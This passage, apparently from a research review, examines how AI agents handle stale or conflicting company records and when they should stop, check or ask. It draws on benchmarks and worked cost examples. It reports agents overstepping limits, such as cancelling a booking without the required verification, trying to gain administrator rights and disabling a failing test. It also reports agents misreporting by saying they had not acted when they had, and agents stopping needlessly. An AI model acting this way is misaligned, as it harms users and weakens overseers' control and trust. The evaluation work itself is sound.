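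Agents often mentioned a problem with a wrong result in their reasoning but passed the result on anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-235B in runs where it adopted a wrong result from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a problem with the result in 96% of these runs and the correct value in 64%. For web search, the figures were 59% and 28%. Some of the problems mentioned were only about rounding or formatting, so the 96% and 59% figures overstate how often the model mentioned a possible error.

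The agents seldom mentioned their doubts in their final answers. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers containing corrupted content included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

How wrong information reaches an agent can also affect whether the agent adopts it. Agents adopted 40% of the wrong arithmetic results when they came from a tool, but only 2% when the user supplied them and 4% when they appeared as background text. There was no such drop for search results. A company that tests an agent by pasting bad data into its prompt may therefore underestimate how often the agent would adopt the same data from a tool.

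### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors, with their accuracy on correct tool results in parentheses.

| Instruction | Web search | Summarizing model | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
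| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling agents to compare results with their prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results most for search and summaries, but it also made agents reject some correct ones. Yang and colleagues recommend telling agents to verify results, which reduced adoption of wrong results with almost no loss of accuracy. This helped only a little in web search, probably because further searches returned the same wrong value. A company's agent would have the same problem if it checked a value by querying the same outdated copy again.

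Reliability labels on search results helped a little. When told to consider the labels, agents adopted 70.3% of errors in results labeled low-reliability and 74.9% of those in results labeled high-reliability, compared with 75.4% without labels or the instruction. Naming the source made even less difference, as agents adopted 72.4% of errors attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% of those attributed to X.

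Despite these small effects, models can take into account where information comes from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting information from different sources and found a consistent order of preference among the sources. The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment had no competing result to use instead, so discounting a result labeled low-reliability did not give them a better answer. Such a label could be more useful when the agent also has a current record.

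Further training achieved little. The most successful method showed three open models pairs of responses and rewarded the one that resisted the error. It reduced how often the models adopted errors in web search by at most 4.7 percentage points. The models did contain some of the information needed to detect errors, since a simple classifier reading their internal activations could almost perfectly distinguish corrupted code results from correct ones. Steering the models with these activations reduced adoption of errors, but strong steering also reduced accuracy on correct results. Arithmetic is also a favorable case, because the model can estimate the result itself.

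If agents were made to distrust all tools, they would make the opposite error and ignore correct results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run code to solve math problems. When the code's result contradicted a model's reasoning, the model often kept its own answer. In every combination of model and test set, the model had ignored a correct result in at least 15% of its errors.

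### How conflict-aware retrieval works

Instead of relying on the model to notice a conflict, a company can have software compare documents before the model answers. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that does this at two points:

1. When someone adds a document, the system divides it into chunks and finds up to 30 similar chunks from other files for each one.
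2. A language model judges whether the new chunk contradicts any of them. If it does, the system withholds the new chunk until a person decides whether to keep the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement.
3. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves 20 chunks, reranks them by relevance and normally keeps five.
4. A second check compares the five chunks and attaches a warning to the answer if any of them conflict.

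They tested it on 100 documents, each in an original version and a revised version with two altered passages. For questions about those passages, the altered text reached the answering model 85% of the time without the first check and 18% with it. The share of correct answers rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, compared with 66.5% when only the original documents were present. The gain was not statistically significant, and the test assumed that a reviewer resolved every real conflict correctly.

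The gain was small partly because the altered answers were often implausible, so the answering model rarely repeated them and more often declined to answer. An old price would be more believable, so keeping it out of the context could matter more.

The first check found 79% of the conflicting pairs of chunks. The pairs it missed typically differed by only one name or number, a difference that the judging model detected but classified as immaterial. Two versions of a price list differ in this way. The warnings at query time appeared for 81% of the questions where both versions were among the five chunks, and for 14% of the questions with no conflict.

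*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects conflicts between documents only at query time, then tries to resolve them. A small classifier compares each pair of five retrieved documents and sends uncertain pairs to a language model. If the documents conflict because they describe different times, the system ranks the newest first. If they express different opinions, it presents all of them. For other factual conflicts, it scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the rest.

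On 500 questions, most with artificially added conflicts, the system answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 53.4% for ordinary RAG. A single prompt asking the same model to find and resolve conflicts reached 65.3%. The automated judge's preference for the system's format may account for about two points of its lead. Removing the step that classifies conflicts lowered the system's score to 63.5%. Removing the notes about conflicts instead lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so the notes mainly help the reader.

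Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model might not treat a changed number as immaterial. Neither experiment involved an agent taking actions. A warning attached to an agent's answer helps only if a person or program reads it before the agent acts.

A third system deals with conflicts between documents and what the model learned in training. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure separately whether two texts are about the same subject and whether they agree on the facts. They give the model both scores, along with an estimate of whether it can answer unaided. The rate at which misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge was 29 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting.

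### Newest or most official

ConflictRAG's scoring combines two rules that companies also use to build golden records: prefer the newest source, and prefer the most authoritative one. How it weighs them is worth following through an example. Let *p*ᵢ be document *i*'s share of the total score on one criterion, and let *m* be the number of documents. The system computes

*E* = −(1/ln *m*) Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

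and gives the criterion a weight proportional to 1 − *E*. If all the documents score the same, *E* is 1 and the criterion gets no weight. The more their scores differ, the more weight it gets.

Suppose an agent finds an approved travel policy from last year and a draft from last week. A model rates the approved policy 0.9 for authority and 0.3 for recency, and the draft 0.5 for authority and 0.9 for recency. With only these two criteria, *E* is 0.94 for authority and 0.81 for recency. Recency therefore gets 76% of the weight, and the system ranks the draft higher. If the model rated the draft's authority at 0.1 instead, authority would get 74% of the weight and the approved policy would rank higher.

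The formula measures how much the documents differ on a criterion, not how much the criterion should count. The system should never prefer an unapproved draft, however recent it is. If the system classified the two policies as describing different times, it would rank them by date alone and prefer the draft in both cases.

The simple rules also fail in cases like these:

| Conflict | Right choice | Prefer the newest | Prefer the official source |
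|---|---|---|---|
| Approved policy from last year, draft from last week | Approved policy | Wrong | Right |
| Current price list from May, purchase order from June that copied the old price | Price list | Wrong | Right |
| January price list in the purchasing system, supplier's May list in an email | Supplier's list | Right | Wrong |
| Refund terms from March and April, for a purchase in March under the March terms | March terms | Wrong | No answer, since both are official |

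*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a similar case in a test that uses invented company policies. For some topics, a recent Slack message contradicts the official policy, but the policy is still the right answer. The test also asks what a policy was on an earlier date, when the newest version would be the wrong answer.

A more careful rule would first exclude drafts, then keep the versions in force on the relevant date, trace copied values back to their origin, and only then choose the newest. To apply it, an agent needs to know each document's approval status, effective dates and origin. Chat messages and emailed price lists often lack some of this information.

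Even this rule would have returned €18.40 for the filter cartridge if it were applied only to approved records. Accepting any newer email would be risky, because a fraudster could change a supplier's bank account by emailing the company. An agent that found the supplier's email would have good reason to doubt the price on file, but would still need someone to confirm the new price.

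## When a doubtful record is a reason to stop

After finding the supplier's email, an agent should decide whether to hold up the filter order based on how serious a mistake would be and how easily it can find out the right price. It also has options besides ordering or refusing.

| Option | In the filter case |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Order at €18.40 without comment |
| Proceed and disclose | Order, and tell the buyer that an emailed list shows €23.10 |
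| Verify | Get the current price from the supplier's own system |
| Ask | Ask the buyer which price applies, then continue |
| Hand over | Give the buyer both price lists and leave the order to them |
| Refuse | Decline to order and give the reason |

Disclosing a doubt helps only if someone can still act on it. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some canceled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem to a user who now had no flight. Liu and colleagues therefore don't count an agent as abstaining if it takes the critical action while voicing doubts. They also don't count one that stops without saying so, because nobody would know that the task is waiting.

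### The stopping rule

Let *p* be the probability that a record is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, and *c* the cost of checking. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is *pL*. If it checks first, it pays *c* and then acts correctly. It should therefore check when

*pL* > *c*

This assumes that the check resolves the doubt and that the company cannot undo the loss. *L* includes only the loss that the right value would have prevented. If every supplier has raised its prices, the company will pay more whatever the agent knows, so *L* excludes the increase.

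The table applies the rule to two actions, with a check that costs $10.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Decision | Checking pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order at a price that may be stale | 5% | $45 | $2.25 | Proceed | 22% |
| Payment to what may be a supplier's old bank account | 1% | $80,000 | $800 | Check | 0.0125% |

The agent is 99% confident in the bank account and 95% confident in the price, yet only the payment needs a check. Any fixed confidence threshold low enough to let the order through unchecked would also let the payment through.

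The rule is a simple case of the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to decision theorists of the 1960s. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now, so a question has no value if its answer could not change the action.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities themselves and ask a question only when its value outweighed the burden of asking. Across tasks such as medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the models were mostly uncertain about what a user wanted, and none of the tests involved wrong company records.

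### Reversible losses and imperfect checks

If the company can undo an action, *L* shrinks to the cost of undoing it plus whatever the company cannot recover. In the filter case, the old price cost the company €840. If the chance of such a loss is 5%, the expected loss is €42, so a €10 check is worthwhile. If the supplier allows cancellation for €20, the expected loss drops to €1 and the agent should order without checking. This holds only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the right to cancel ends after two days and the invoice arrives after a week, the loss is still €840.

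An agent can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model should offer to archive them instead. Similarly, an agent that doubts whether a customer record is a duplicate could deactivate it rather than delete it, so that the record can be restored if it turns out not to be one.

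Real checks also miss errors and raise false alarms. Let *d* be the probability that a check detects a wrong record, *f* the probability that it rejects a correct one, and *F* the cost of stopping needlessly. The check pays when

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the $80,000 payment would go to an old account. A $10 phone call would detect an old account half the time, but it would also block 5% of correct payments, at a cost of $200 each in late fees. The call would prevent an expected loss of $400 at an expected cost of $19.90, so the agent should still arrange it. Querying the same outdated database again would never detect the old account, so it is worthless however large the payment is.

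If the account passes the phone check, the probability that it is wrong falls only to about 0.5%, and the expected loss is still more than $400. A second check of the same quality would also be worth its cost, provided it does not miss the same errors as the first.

An agent that searches for the right value may also find nothing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose purchasing agents each lack a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may contain it. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search would then find it half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there. At some point, asking the manager becomes a better choice than searching again.

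Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay as separate costs. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the manager may answer while it works. But the manager can answer only one question at a time, so a question from one agent delays answers to the others. The cost of asking therefore rises with the number of questions already waiting, rather than staying fixed at $10. Wang and colleagues assume that answers are always correct, but a manager may confirm an old price from memory.

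### Stopping at every contradiction

A company might prefer a simpler rule under which agents stop whenever two records contradict each other. The argument for it has three premises:

1. When two records contradict each other, at least one is wrong.
2. An agent that continues may therefore act on a wrong record.
3. Acting on a wrong record is worse than stopping.

Two values that differ are often both right, and an agent that stopped at every difference would halt a great deal of work. If 5% of the values an agent reads differ from a value stored elsewhere, and these differences are independent, the agent will find at least one difference in 64% of tasks that involve 20 values. The share of items in conflict was far higher than 5% on the public stock and flight websites.

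An agent can avoid most mistakes by rarely acting. Zhang observes that a data system can likewise avoid every unsupported claim by never answering, and so proposes measuring how many requests it answers as well as how often it is wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly lists both unnecessary check-ins on simple agentic tasks and severe or irreversible harm as faults.

The second premise matters only if the two values lead to different actions, which they did not for customer 301's $20,000 order. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an uncertain fact matters in 43 planning tasks where the agent's records are incomplete or out of date. A solver finds the plan that holds up best whether or not a given fact is true, then calculates how far this plan could fall short of the best result. If the shortfall is zero, the agent does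 not need to know whether the fact is true.

One task is to choose a recipe for a candy blend when two ingredient prices are out of date. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about that price would gain nothing. Correcting the price of maltose changes the best recipe, and without the correct maltose price, even the safest recipe could fall about 9% short of the best profit.

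The third premise fails for the $45 order, where a check costs more than it saves. The premise also assumes that stopping gets the problem fixed, which depends on how carefully people read the agent's questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

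Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But other evidence points the same way. In a survey of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically.

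If people who approve payments became careless at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, needless questions would make the necessary ones less useful. For a $15,000 payment with a 1% chance of going to the wrong account, asking early in a session would prevent an expected loss of $25.50. Asking after 50 other questions would prevent only $7.50, which is less than the $10 it costs to ask.

How the agent asks may matter too. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, though some may have disliked a plan rather than found an error in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. For a doubtful payment, the agent could show both account numbers, their dates and the amount at stake, instead of a button marked "approve".

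One argument for the simple rule is that agents often cannot tell which disagreements matter. In the planning tasks, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41% of similar-looking facts that made no difference. On the larger tasks, this small gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered on those tasks, although it asked about 11 questions per task.

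Those agents had to guess what was missing, whereas an agent that sees two conflicting values can work out what it would do with each. But when there are several contradictions, testing them one at a time is not enough. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute ride limit made no difference by itself, but it changed the best plan once the agent knew the other missing facts.

The defender can also object that the agent may estimate *p* poorly. A rough estimate is often enough, since the $45 order should go ahead for any *p* below 22% and the $80,000 payment needs a check for any *p* above 0.0125%. The main danger is that the agent will be overconfident about the payment. If it put the risk at one in 10,000, it would expect to lose $8 and skip the $10 check, when the true expected loss is $800. A company therefore has good reason to require a check whenever the bank details for a large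 payment conflict, rather than let the agent decide. Requiring a check for small orders that the company can cancel would mostly waste time.

### Hard cases

An agent doesn't need to delay an emailed order because the supplier's fax number is out of date, though it could report the number for correction. But an old fax number may mean that nobody has updated the supplier's record in years, which makes the bank account more likely to be out of date too. The agent should therefore take the old number into account when it pays the supplier.

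Sometimes a written rule settles a conflict between records. For example, finance is the system of record for customer 301's credit limit, so the agent should use finance's $50,000 without asking anyone. The finance figure could still be wrong, so if the agent turns down an order that the sales system's $80,000 limit would have allowed, it should mention the higher limit so a person can review the decision.

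When no record settles a conflict, the agent can look for an action that is acceptable either way, as OpenAI recommends when uncertainty remains. If two contracts signed on the same day give a supplier's payment terms as 30 and 60 days, paying by day 30 satisfies both. When records conflict over a supplier's bank account, there is no such option. The agent should hold the payment, have someone call the supplier on a number that did not come with the new bank details, and process other invoices in the meantime. If it cannot arrange the call, it should hand the case to a person.

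Before anyone finds the supplier's email, nothing contradicts the €18.40 price, so an agent that stops only at contradictions will order. An agent that follows the stopping rule might still check, because it can estimate *p* from how often prices change, and a 5% chance of losing €840 justifies a €10 check. If the tool does not return the price's date, the agent has to rely on the company's overall rate of stale prices, which is a much cruder guide.

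### How annotators draw the line

In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) had people make similar judgments about scenarios in which an agent has learned something in one conversation and may use it in another.

| Right action | What the agent learned | Later situation |
|---|---|---|
| Remember permanently | The user always prefers dark mode | Setting up a new workspace |
| Limit to the original task | The user wants APA style for one report | Preparing an unrelated report |
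| Verify | A restaurant is open tonight | Relying on this next month |
| Ask the user | The user wants something "like last time" | Several earlier documents fit |

Whether an agent should verify a doubtful record elsewhere or ask the user depends on who has authority over the fact. The agent should check facts about the world that can change with an outside source, and ask the user only about what the user meant. For example, it should confirm a supplier's bank account with the supplier, since the buyer may remember only the old one, but ask the buyer what "the usual order" means, since only the buyer can explain it.

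Under Li and colleagues' guide, annotators choose verification when a claim about a policy is dated or second-hand and an authoritative source is available. If two claims conflict and neither clearly takes precedence, they choose to ask the user. If it remains unclear whether the agent should remember something permanently, they choose a more cautious action.

Two outside annotators separately judged 70 written scenarios and agreed on 94% of them. Two other annotators agreed on only 74% of 35 items based on real conversations, so the distinctions are harder to apply outside prepared examples. Agreement also does not show that the distinctions are the right ones. Li and colleagues assumed that a wrong permanent memory does more harm than an unnecessary question, but did not measure the harm from either.

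The four models tested were better at recognizing when to verify than when to ask. With a short set of rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in all 18 scenarios that called for verification and in 8 of the 12 that called for a question. The small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 17 of the verification scenarios and 1 of the question scenarios. The difference between the two kinds of scenario was not statistically significant for either Claude model. The rules in the prompt also left out the guide's instruction to ask about unresolved conflicts.

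## Whether agents stop

Li, Yao and Zheng gave annotators scenarios that already described each problem. An agent on the job has to notice the problem itself, then tell someone and hold off on acting. In the filter case, that means noticing the €23.10 in the supplier's email, telling the buyer, and waiting for the buyer's reply before placing the order.

An agent can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. In the overreliance study, models often mentioned a problem while reasoning but did not warn the user about it. The best existing model in STALE often accepted assumptions that it could recognize as outdated.

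### Noticing a bad result

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested what agents notice by changing one tool response at a time. Its software runs an agent on a task and records every tool response. It then reruns the task, replacing one of the recorded responses with a faulty version and keeping the rest the same. Any change in the agent's behavior should therefore come from the fault.

The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four of the faults are tool errors such as timeouts, four are attacks such as hidden instructions, and four are data faults. To pass a data fault, an agent had to point out that a value might be out of date, acknowledge a contradiction, recognize an irrelevant result, or treat an empty result as missing information. (An empty search for unpaid invoices may mean that the search failed, so the agent should not conclude that the customer has paid.)

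The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed. Gemini ran in two configurations.

| Agent | Stale (of 10) | Contradictory (of 10) | Irrelevant (of 10) | Empty (of 10) | All data faults (of 40) | Tool errors (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 39 | 37 |
| Gemini-ZS | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 40 | 37 |
| Gemini-ReAct | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 40 | 37 |
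| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 26 | 38 |

Every agent did worst on the data faults. A timeout comes with an error message, but a stale value does not.

One scenario asked for India's current population. The faulty tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year in its own field. Llama and both Gemini agents presented the figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that the census was old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure. Three of the five agents therefore ignored the date they were given, whereas Besanson's models never received one. Unlike a supplier's current price, a newer population figure was probably also in the agents' training data.

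Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. Retrying failed calls raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, and all the fixes together raised its score on empty results from 1 to 7. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 with every fix. The fixes retried failed calls, checked the structure of results, or filtered out hidden instructions, and a stale value triggers none of these. A rule that compares the year in the result with today's date might have done better.

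Each fault has only ten scenarios, so differences of two or three passes may be due to chance. The scoring of contradictions is also strict. An agent is supposed to fail if it picks one of the conflicting values, even though picking the one from the system of record is sometimes right. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and say that readers should treat the findings as a hypothesis.

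### Why the tasks come in pairs

AgentCheck mostly shows whether agents notice a fault and mention it. A test of whether they hold back an action must also check that they act when they should, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly. AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, does this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and one it should not, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the data or the tools.

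An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails the second task of every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *q* passes a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

In one pair of tasks, the user asks for a briefing based on a presentation that should be the approved 2024 draft of some privacy legislation, and asks the agent to confirm in a registry that 2024 is the approved version. In the task the agent should not complete, the file's metadata lists 2024, but the registry lists 2025 as the approved version. The agent should report the mismatch instead of delivering the briefing as if the draft were approved. This is easier than most conflicts in company records because the user has told the agent which two records to compare.

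A program checks whether the agent took the action in question, and another language model judges whether the agent refused or asked for clarification in its final message. About half of the tasks require only a report, and for those the result depends only on the language model's judgment.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, whose paired accuracy averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 practically tied with it. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but abstained on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

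Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average paired accuracy of 28%. The best model in this category, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 40%. The average was 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. An agent can discover a missing tool by reading its list of tools, but it can find a conflict only by comparing two results that each look normal.

The table divides all runs of the tasks that agents should not complete by what the agent did and said.

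| | Refused or asked | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Acted | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Agents in the upper right cell did no damage, but they left the user without a result or an explanation. Agents in the lower left cell acted and then told the user they had not, or raised the problem too late. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten runs on tasks that asked for a change.

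Each model ran each task once, and the 95% intervals for paired accuracy extend about 5.5 percentage points on either side. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people do on the same tasks, so it is unclear how far 59.5% falls short of what a careful employee would score.

### What agents had already seen

In three of the categories, including conflicting evidence, the reason to stop appears only in a tool result. Liu and colleagues checked when that reason first appeared in all 1,637 runs of these tasks. Agents abstained correctly in 62.6% of the runs. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the result that should have stopped it. In 23%, it never came across that result, and in 3%, it acted too early to have seen it.

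Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed to comply with what they knew. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the 74% figure, because a model may receive a result without recognizing what is wrong with it. In a health-data task, GPS records put the user at two places 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is too fast for someone on foot. None of the models flagged this as a problem. Some called a verification tool that compared only timestamps, and treated a pass as proof that the data were sound. Others said the user was probably in transit, which is reasonable, since 7 km in ten minutes is an ordinary driving speed.

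In other cases the agent clearly noticed the problem. GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analyzed its contents anyway. In another task, the user wanted a booking canceled only if a verification tool confirmed the traveler's identity, but the tool returned an error every time it was called. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and canceled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't call the tool and canceled after checking the traveler against the user's account. That check may have established the right identity, but canceling without the tool's confirmation broke the user's condition.

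The 74% therefore includes both agents that overlooked a problem and agents that recognized it and went ahead. Liu and colleagues do not report how many did each.

### Caution and discrimination

A model can stop on more of the tasks where it should either by getting better at distinguishing them from tasks where it should act, or by stopping more often on all tasks. Liu and colleagues separate these with two measures from signal detection theory. *H* is the share of tasks requiring a stop on which the model stops, and *A* is the share of tasks requiring action on which it stops. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

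*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model discriminates better. A positive *c* means it leans toward acting, and a negative *c* means it leans toward stopping. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 discriminated about equally well, with *d*′ values of 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 needed more evidence before it would stop, with a *c* of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7.

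Liu and colleagues then added a strict instruction to three models' prompts. The models had to check that the request was consistent and that tool results did not contradict it, and refuse or ask if any check failed.

| Model | Prompt | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both in a pair | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
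| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

The instruction helped the two models that had tended to act rather than stop. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped more often with the instruction but was no better at telling when it should stop, and its rate of needless stops rose from 18.8% to 40.7%. A company may see smaller gains than the test showed, because Liu and colleagues knew which problems the test contained when they wrote the instruction.

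Paired accuracy weights needless and missed stops equally, but the stopping rule does not. Suppose the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 applied to $80,000 payments, with a 1% chance of a wrong account and a $200 cost for each needless stop. Compared with the original prompt, the strict prompt would prevent about $111 in expected losses per payment and add about $43 in costs from needless stops. A company might therefore want the strict prompt for large payments, despite its lower score, and the original one for small orders.

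### Working on after the evidence is in

Two studies from October 2026 come closer to showing whether agents act on what they know. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software bugs to fix and then obstructed the work, for instance by making the source folder read-only. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what an agent would have to observe to know that it could not continue without help. For the read-only folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either check who owned the folder or try and fail to change its permissions.

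When the obstacle required outside help, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had sufficient evidence.

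They then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them to use it when they could not fix a problem themselves.

| With an obstacle that required outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Reached the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
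| Made an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The tool did little harm overall. When a fault was temporary and would have cleared after one or two failed calls, agents with the tool handed over too early in ten of about 1,600 runs, and the repair failed in all ten. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults dropped from 70.1% to 63.7%. Each needless handover also takes up someone's time.

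A handover helps only if the recipient can continue the work. In the study, 99.7% of the agents' reports fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done and verified. If an agent left this out when handing over a half-finished order, the buyer might place the order twice.

These agents received error messages, which make an obstacle obvious. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious failure, in which a search tool keeps returning irrelevant text. Their agents had eight actions to answer a factual question. After each search, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation that the model would not see again.

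The models labeled a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time but kept searching. After five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared moments at the same step of a run. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless, and in the other, it had judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful. If the agent acted on its judgments, it should stop more often in the first group. The four open models they tested stopped more often in the second, by a small margin of 2 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because a useful result gave them something to answer with.

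Extra information in the prompt mostly changed when the agents stopped. When told how many actions they had, the smaller models waited until the last one, so they waited twice as long when the limit doubled from eight to 16. Writing the rule "answer after five useless results" into the prompt worked only partly, and displaying a running count did not make agents follow it. When the software around the model enforced the rule, the agents stopped in line with their own judgments.

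"Stopping" here means giving up the search and answering from memory. This made sense in the test, where a wrong guess scored no worse than no answer. But an agent whose price source is failing should use another source or ask the buyer, rather than order based on a guessed price. The test also offered a backup search tool. When the main tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on only 17% of questions.

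### Wrong actions after correct reading

A related gap appears when agents choose between actions. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 18 models on 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. They asked each model what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. Most of the models were fast ones that pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning.

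For the six most accurate fast systems and GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, most wrong actions came in situations the model had read correctly, meaning that it had answered every factual question about them correctly. The share was 85% for GPT-6.1 Sol, largely because it read 94% of all situations correctly. Misreading still mattered a great deal, since GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrongly in 30% of the situations it misread and about 10% of those it read correctly.

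Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They built situations in which the facts fully determined the right action, and looked at models that answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts. These models did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to extract the facts from the history and decide in one go. A short program that applied the rules to the models' own factual answers was right 96 to 100% of the time.

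In another test, the researchers changed a policy. Models read the new version correctly but acted on it in only 22 to 72% of cases. An agent might likewise quote a company's new return policy accurately and then process a return under the old one.

In a review of data systems for agents, Zhang takes the study as evidence that the gap exists but not as a measure of how common it is, because none of the study's tests involved agents working with company data.

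### Newer models

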